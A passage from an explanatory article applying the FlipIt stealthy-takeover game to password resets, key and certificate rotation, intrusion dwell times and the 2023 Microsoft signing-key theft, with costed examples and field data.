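In the other exception, both players are trained. *PoolFlip* describes a version of Flip-PSRO that adds earlier copies of the defender to the pool of opponents, with a player losing 0.1 points for each check. When a late copy played an early one, they reached a stalemate in which both kept checking and flipping back. If each flips every second step, as the description suggests, each has control half the time and loses about 55 points over a game. Either would do better by never flipping, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. The stalemate resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma in Rivest's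 table of slow and fast players, except that both players now flip so fast that they lose points. The training also made the defender worse against the original attackers.

Neither copy was still learning during that game. A proper test would let two programs adapt to each other for a long time, then freeze one and retrain the other to see whether it could do better against the frozen one. *PoolFlip* leaves learning by both players, and whether it leads to an equilibrium, to future work.

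*Flip-Team* (2026) describes a takeover game in which a person and an autonomous system share control of a machine. Both choose when to take control, and the person has more authority. They try to minimise the same total cost, so the game has no attacker. It may help engineers plan handovers.

There seem to be no published experiments in which language models play FlipIt. They would make interesting opponents because a model that can read the rules and do the arithmetic might work out an opponent's periodic timetable from a few flips, without the thousands of practice steps that QFlip needs. Games between two such models could also show whether players who understand the game settle on the equilibrium rates, agree to flip less, or spend more on flips than the resource is worth.

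## Passwords and keys in practice: costed examples and field records

To get advice from FlipIt, a defender needs to know what a flip costs her, what it costs the attacker, and what control is worth. In 2012, Bowers and colleagues, who included the game's four inventors, supplied these numbers for two everyday decisions: how often to reset a password and how often to change a company's keys. They took some figures from industry surveys and assumed the rest, and they described the password figures as illustrative only. How sensitive the answers are to these figures matters more than the answers themselves.

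### A password worth two dollars a day

The first example is an employee's email account. A reset costs $17, based on the analyst firm Gartner's estimate of $17.23 for the average password-reset call to the help desk at a large drinks company. A theft costs between $4 and $30, the black-market price range for a stolen email password in a 2008 report by the security firm Symantec. Control is worth $2 a day to whoever has it, a figure Bowers and colleagues reached by assuming that an account is worth about ten times what it costs to reset the password every 90 days. A reset therefore costs as much as 8.5 days of control are worth, and a theft costs as much as 2 to 15 days.

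Resetting passwords every 90 days was common practice at the time. Bowers and colleagues model the thief as a last-move attacker. Against such an attacker, 90-day resets leave the employee in control for almost no time, and the company loses 19 cents a day on them.

They recommend resetting at random moments instead, using the exponential strategy. The table shows the company's best schedule of this kind for five prices.

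| Cost of a theft | Average time between resets | Thief steals again every | Company's share of control | Company's net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | 35 days | 6% | $0.06 |
| $10 | 115 days | 38 days | 15% | $0.15 |
| $18 | 62 days | 41 days | 27% | $0.27 |
| $20 | 10 days | never | 100% | $0.30 |
| $30 | 15 days | never | 100% | $0.87 |

(For the $18 theft, Bowers and colleagues print 66 days. Solving their equation without rounding gives 62.)

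When the cost of a theft rises from $18 to $20, or from 9 to 10 days of control, the best average gap between resets falls from about two months to ten days. The company does better to tolerate the thief when a theft costs less than roughly $20, and to reset often enough to keep him out when it costs more. At exactly $20, it can reset every 55 days on average and let the thief read the mail 70 percent of the time, or reset every 10 days and keep him out, and either plan nets about 30 cents a day. Few managers would be indifferent between those outcomes, but they score almost the same because resetting every ten days costs $620 a year, for an account worth $730 a year.

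Randomising resets matters less than Bowers and colleagues suggest. Against a thief who pays $20 or more, regular resets just under every ten days would drive him out at the same cost as random ones. The 90-day policy fails against him because it is too slow. Exponential play also isn't the best random schedule. Using the method from the section on last-move attackers, the company could wait 9 days after each reset and then a random time averaging 4.5 days. That would drive out the $18 thief and net 74 cents a day instead of 27. With such schedules, driving the thief out becomes the better plan once he pays about $13.

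The value of the account is the least well-supported figure, and every interval in the table depends on it. If control were worth $20 a day instead of $2, the company should still tolerate the $18 thief and drive out the $20 one, because that choice depends only on the ratio of the two flip costs. But every interval would shrink to a tenth of its length, so the company would reset passwords every 6 days against the $18 thief and every day against the $20 one.

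The $17 figure is doubtful too. It is the price of helping someone who is locked out, and most planned resets need no call to the help desk. They still take up employees' time and require them to memorize a new password, which Bowers and colleagues call a substantial intangible burden.

### Ten thousand keys

The second example is a company with 10,000 keys, each protecting a directory of an employee's documents. Changing a key costs $1. While a thief has a copy of a key, the company loses $200 a year and he makes $4 a year by selling what he reads. One attack costs him $10,000 and gets him all the keys.

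Only the $200 comes from data on losses. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, had estimated that responding to a breach costs about $204 per stolen credit card record. Bowers and colleagues turned this one-time cost, which was for a different kind of data, into a yearly loss.

With all 10,000 keys, the thief makes $40,000 a year, so he recovers the cost of his attack in three months. The company deters a last-move attacker by changing its keys slightly more often than every three months, which costs about $4 per key per year and protects $200. If the attacker can't learn the schedule, changing the keys slightly more often than every six months is enough.

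This deterrent is cheap because the documents are worth only a fiftieth as much to the thief as to the company. If the thief is instead a spy who values reading them as much as the company values keeping them private, he recovers his $10,000 in 1.8 days. To keep him out, the company would have to change every key 200 times a year, which would cost as much as control is worth. The three-month schedule therefore deters a thief who wants to sell the documents but not this spy, and the advanced persistent threats that inspired the game often want to read documents, as he does.

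Bowers and colleagues then suppose that the company hands its keys to a cloud provider, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any one key. If the provider notices, the thief makes nothing. A thief who takes n keys can therefore expect to make

4n × (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ dollars a year

Each extra key the attacker steals raises both his income and his risk of being noticed. His best choice is still to take all 10,000, but he now has only a 37 percent chance of going unnoticed, and his expected income falls from $40,000 to about $14,700 a year. He needs 248 days to recover his costs, so the company can change its keys at that interval instead of every three months, which cuts its yearly cost per key from $4 to $1.47.

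The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If the provider noticed one stolen key in 1,000, the thief would do best to take only about 1,000 keys, and the safe interval would be 6.8 years. The formula also assumes that the provider gets a separate chance to notice each stolen key. A thief who copies one database containing all the keys may set off at most one alarm. If that alarm has a 50 percent chance of going off, the safe interval is six months, however many keys he takes.

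### Resets that leave the thief in

Both calculations assume that a flip always works. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this for passwords in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, using closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where everyone had to choose a new password every three months. They asked how often someone who knew an old password could work out a later one.

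The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 accounts, without the users' names. They cracked about 31,000 of these, which gave them a usable old password for 7,752 accounts. Their program then altered the old passwords in ways that people commonly do, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", doubling an exclamation mark or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. It tried combinations of up to three changes, in an order learned from other accounts.

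The program found 41 percent of the later passwords, in less than three seconds each on average. Zhang and colleagues drew each target at random from all the passwords that came after the old one, so some of the thief's knowledge would have survived several resets. Among accounts whose owners had made such a change before, the program found 63 percent. The sample leaves out accounts for which the researchers had no old password to start from, but even if the program had failed on all of those, it would have found about 31 percent overall.

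Those figures apply when the thief can make unlimited guesses, for example on a stolen encrypted file. A live account usually locks after a few wrong guesses. A simpler version of the program got into 13 percent of such accounts within five guesses and 18 percent within ten.

In FlipIt's terms, the owner pays for a full flip and sometimes gets nothing. If 18 percent of resets fail, the company in the email example pays $17 for each reset but $20.70 for each one that works. With exponential play, the thief's price above which the company should drive him out instead of tolerating him rises from $20 to about $24. If 41 percent fail, that threshold rises to $34, which is above anything in Symantec's range, so the company should tolerate every thief in the example. These calculations assume that failures are spread evenly among employees. Since people who alter an old password once tend to do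 it again, resets probably protect some employees well and others hardly at all.

Official advice has since turned against scheduled resets. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, services must not make users change passwords periodically, but must force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The previous edition said only that they "should not" require periodic changes. In its FAQ on that edition, NIST explained that people pick weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and that they often just increase a number in the old password, which gives a false sense of security.

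A service that follows this rule flips only after it notices something, so a thief who reads mail without triggering an alarm can keep his access for years. NIST tries instead to make theft harder, which raises the attacker's flip cost. It requires a password that is an account's only protection to have at least 15 characters, and it requires services to refuse passwords that are common or known to have leaked.

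The rule does not conflict with NIST's advice to replace cryptographic keys on a schedule. Software generates each new key at random, so a thief learns nothing about it from the old one. A password manager can generate random passwords too, so resetting to one is also a full flip.

Many people fail to change their passwords after a leak. *Empirical Analysis of User Passwords across Online Services* examines 61.5 million passwords belonging to 28.8 million people at 107 services. It reports that 52 percent of these people reused a password or a modified version of it, and that some went on using leaked passwords at other services for years. A thief who has bought one list of passwords can therefore use it to take over the same people's accounts at other services, even if those accounts have never been broken into.

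### Certificates that expire sooner

Password rules have moved away from scheduled changes, but the rules for websites now require more scheduled changes. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a trusted company vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. The website holds the matching private key. A thief who copies this key can pose as the site to any browser whose traffic he can redirect, for as long as the browser accepts the certificate.

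In April 2025, certificate issuers and the makers of the main browsers voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025). Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 issuers voted in favour, five issuers abstained and nobody voted against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The change became part of the industry's rules on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025).

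The Forum gave six reasons, and stolen keys appear only as part of one of them:

- The facts in a certificate become less reliable with age.
- An outdated certificate can let a former owner of the domain, or someone else with the key, impersonate the site.
- Issuers sometimes make mistakes, which a shorter life limits.
- Frequent renewal pushes companies to automate it.
- Revocation, the system for cancelling certificates early, works poorly.
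- The industry can replace a broken algorithm faster if old certificates expire soon.

The fifth reason bears most directly on FlipIt. An owner who discovers a theft can have the certificate revoked, but this protects a visitor only if word of the revocation reaches the visitor's browser. The Forum says that browsers have to query a third party, that these queries slow pages down or time out, and that issuers don't always revoke certificates when they should. Revocation is therefore a flip that may fail. Expiry needs no message, because the browser checks the date on the certificate. The Forum calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

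In *Stale TLS Certificates*, a study the Forum cites, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) looked for certificates whose keys were held by someone who should no longer have been able to use them. They found that reducing the maximum certificate life from 398 days to 90 would cut this access by 75 percent. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. If a key falls into the wrong hands at a random moment in its certificate's life, half of that life remains on average. That is 199 days under the 398-day limit, 45 days under a 90-day limit (77 percent less), and about 24 days under a 47-day limit.

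Most of the cases in the study were not thefts. An Internet Society article by one of the researchers lists 493 certificates a day with compromised keys, 2,593 where the domain had changed owners, and 9,495 where a site had left the company that managed its certificate. The three counts cover different years. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had exploited these keys.

Renewing a certificate also doesn't always change the key. Ayrey and Leon point out that an owner can use the same private key for successive certificates, and that some widely used software does this by design. A thief who has copied the key then keeps control through every renewal, so the shorter limit on certificate lifetimes makes such a site renew more often but doesn't add any flips.

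The Forum does not estimate what a renewal costs or what a thief would pay for a key, so its schedule is not a FlipIt calculation. But the schedule does lower the defender's cost per move. A company that renews by hand once a year must renew nearly eight times as often under the final limit, which makes automation hard to avoid. Once software handles renewals, each additional one costs very little.

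### How long intruders stay

In FlipIt, the defender discovers a loss only by flipping, if at all. Real defenders also have alarms and hear from outsiders. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, covers investigations from 2025. Victims found the first evidence of a break-in themselves in 52 percent of cases, an outside organisation told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14 percent.

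Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, and in ransomware cases 44 percent of victims first learned of the attack from the attacker. These attackers no longer need stealth once they are ready to demand payment, so FlipIt describes only the earlier part of the attack. In some cases, one group breaks in and another takes over. The median time between the break-in and this handover was 22 seconds in 2025, far too short for any schedule of key changes to interrupt.

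In the median intrusion, the attacker had been inside for 14 days before the victim found out, up from 11 days a year earlier. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers a way back in, lasted 393 days on average. These long intrusions resemble the game much more closely than the typical one does.

More than half of the spies in Mandiant's sample stayed in their victims' networks for more than 90 days. If a victim of such a stay was changing its passwords and keys every 90 days, at least one change failed to remove the intruder. Mandiant doesn't report how often the victims changed their passwords and keys, but *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders for whom a new password would make no difference. Some create their own administrator accounts that bypass password rotation. Others hide the BRICKSTORM backdoor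 in network equipment, where it routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups.

In both cases the defender needs the larger flip that cleans the whole organisation at once. She has to know where the intruder has been to do that, but Mandiant warns that many companies delete their logs after 90 days. By the time such a company discovers a 393-day intrusion, it has deleted the logs of how the intrusion began.

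### The signing key that Microsoft stopped changing

In May and June 2023 a group of hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They used a copy of a Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the short pieces of signed data that an email server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in, so they didn't need anyone's password. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of government and industry experts, interviewed Microsoft and 19 other organisations and individuals.

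Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It changed the keys for its business login system automatically but changed the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 the manual process contributed to a major outage of its cloud services, and the company stopped changing the consumer keys altogether. It had planned to automate the process but had not done so by 2023. The responsible staff received no alerts about the age of the keys in use. A separate flaw led business email systems to accept tokens signed with a consumer key.

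The theft went unnoticed, but a customer, the State Department, spotted the key's use. On 15 June 2023 the department saw unusual access to its mailboxes, helped by an alert it had written for a type of log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive subscription. It told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and found only on 26 June that the tokens were signed with its own key. By then the intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

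The Board dates the cancellation of the key to 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery on the 26th. Whatever the date, the cancellation worked. The hackers noticed the flip at once and almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but could not establish how or when the hackers got the key, so nobody knows how long they had controlled it. The company believes the theft was probably connected to an intrusion by the same group between April and August 2021, but has no specific evidence of this. If that is right, the intrusion began a month after Microsoft had meant to retire the key, and the hackers had it for about two years.

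The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing its keys by hand, automated the process or set up an alert for old keys. Changing the key might not have prevented the intrusion, because intruders who could take the 2016 key in the summer of 2021 might have taken its successor instead. But they would then have had to come back for each new key, risking discovery every time.

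Microsoft's decision to stop changing keys resembles dropping out, which would have been the best strategy in FlipIt only if the cost of changing keys had to stay high. Microsoft could have lowered that cost, since it had already automated key changes in its business system. The Board recommends that cloud companies change such keys automatically and often, for example every month. It also recommends measures that FlipIt doesn't cover because they reduce the value of a stolen key. A company can give each customer a separate key. It can also keep a list of every token it has issued and reject any that isn't on the list, so that a thief who has the key still can't forge a usable token.

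Google's investigators linked at least one entity tied to these hackers to the group behind the Aurora campaign and the 2011 SecurID breach at RSA, which prompted the invention of FlipIt. If the link is correct, some of the same people were still stealing keys twelve years later. The Board states that the attackers in the 2011 breach stole the secret keys that generate the tokens' codes. RSA had not confirmed this at the time.

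### Thefts and costs that nobody records

Mandiant's figures include only break-ins that somebody discovered. The theft of the Microsoft key was also discovered, because the hackers used the key on a customer who kept the right logs. Leaving out undiscovered cases affects estimates of time in control, which FlipIt scores, more than it affects counts of break-ins. Suppose that out of 100 intruders, victims find 80 after 14 days each and the other 20 stay for three years without anyone noticing. The records would show a typical stay of 14 days but omit 95 percent of the attackers' total time in control.

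Better detection can make the figures look worse. If the victims in this example began to find the long-staying intruders, the average recorded stay would rise, even though the intruders would lose access sooner than before. Mandiant attributes the increase in its median from 11 to 14 days largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities. That could mean either that there were more such intruders in 2025 or that more victims caught them.

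Costs are as hard to find as thefts. Bowers and colleagues had a market price for stolen email passwords, but there is no public price for a key like Microsoft's, and a state that wants one may not care what it costs. The defender's cost should be easier to measure, yet neither the Forum nor the Board gives a figure. Averaging only ordinary changes can also understate the cost. If changing a key takes $1,000 of labour, and one change in 100 causes an outage that costs $1 million, the true average cost is $11,000. A company that has not yet had the outage would estimate $1,000.

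Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked private keys without waiting for victims to report them. They collected leaked keys and compared them with the public logs in which issuers record certificates. Where a key matched a certificate, they checked whether the certificate was still valid and whether the website was still using the key. This method directly identifies owners who have lost exclusive control of a key and not yet replaced it. But it can only find keys that have leaked to places where researchers can collect them, so it will probably miss keys copied by spies, who have good reason to keep them secret.
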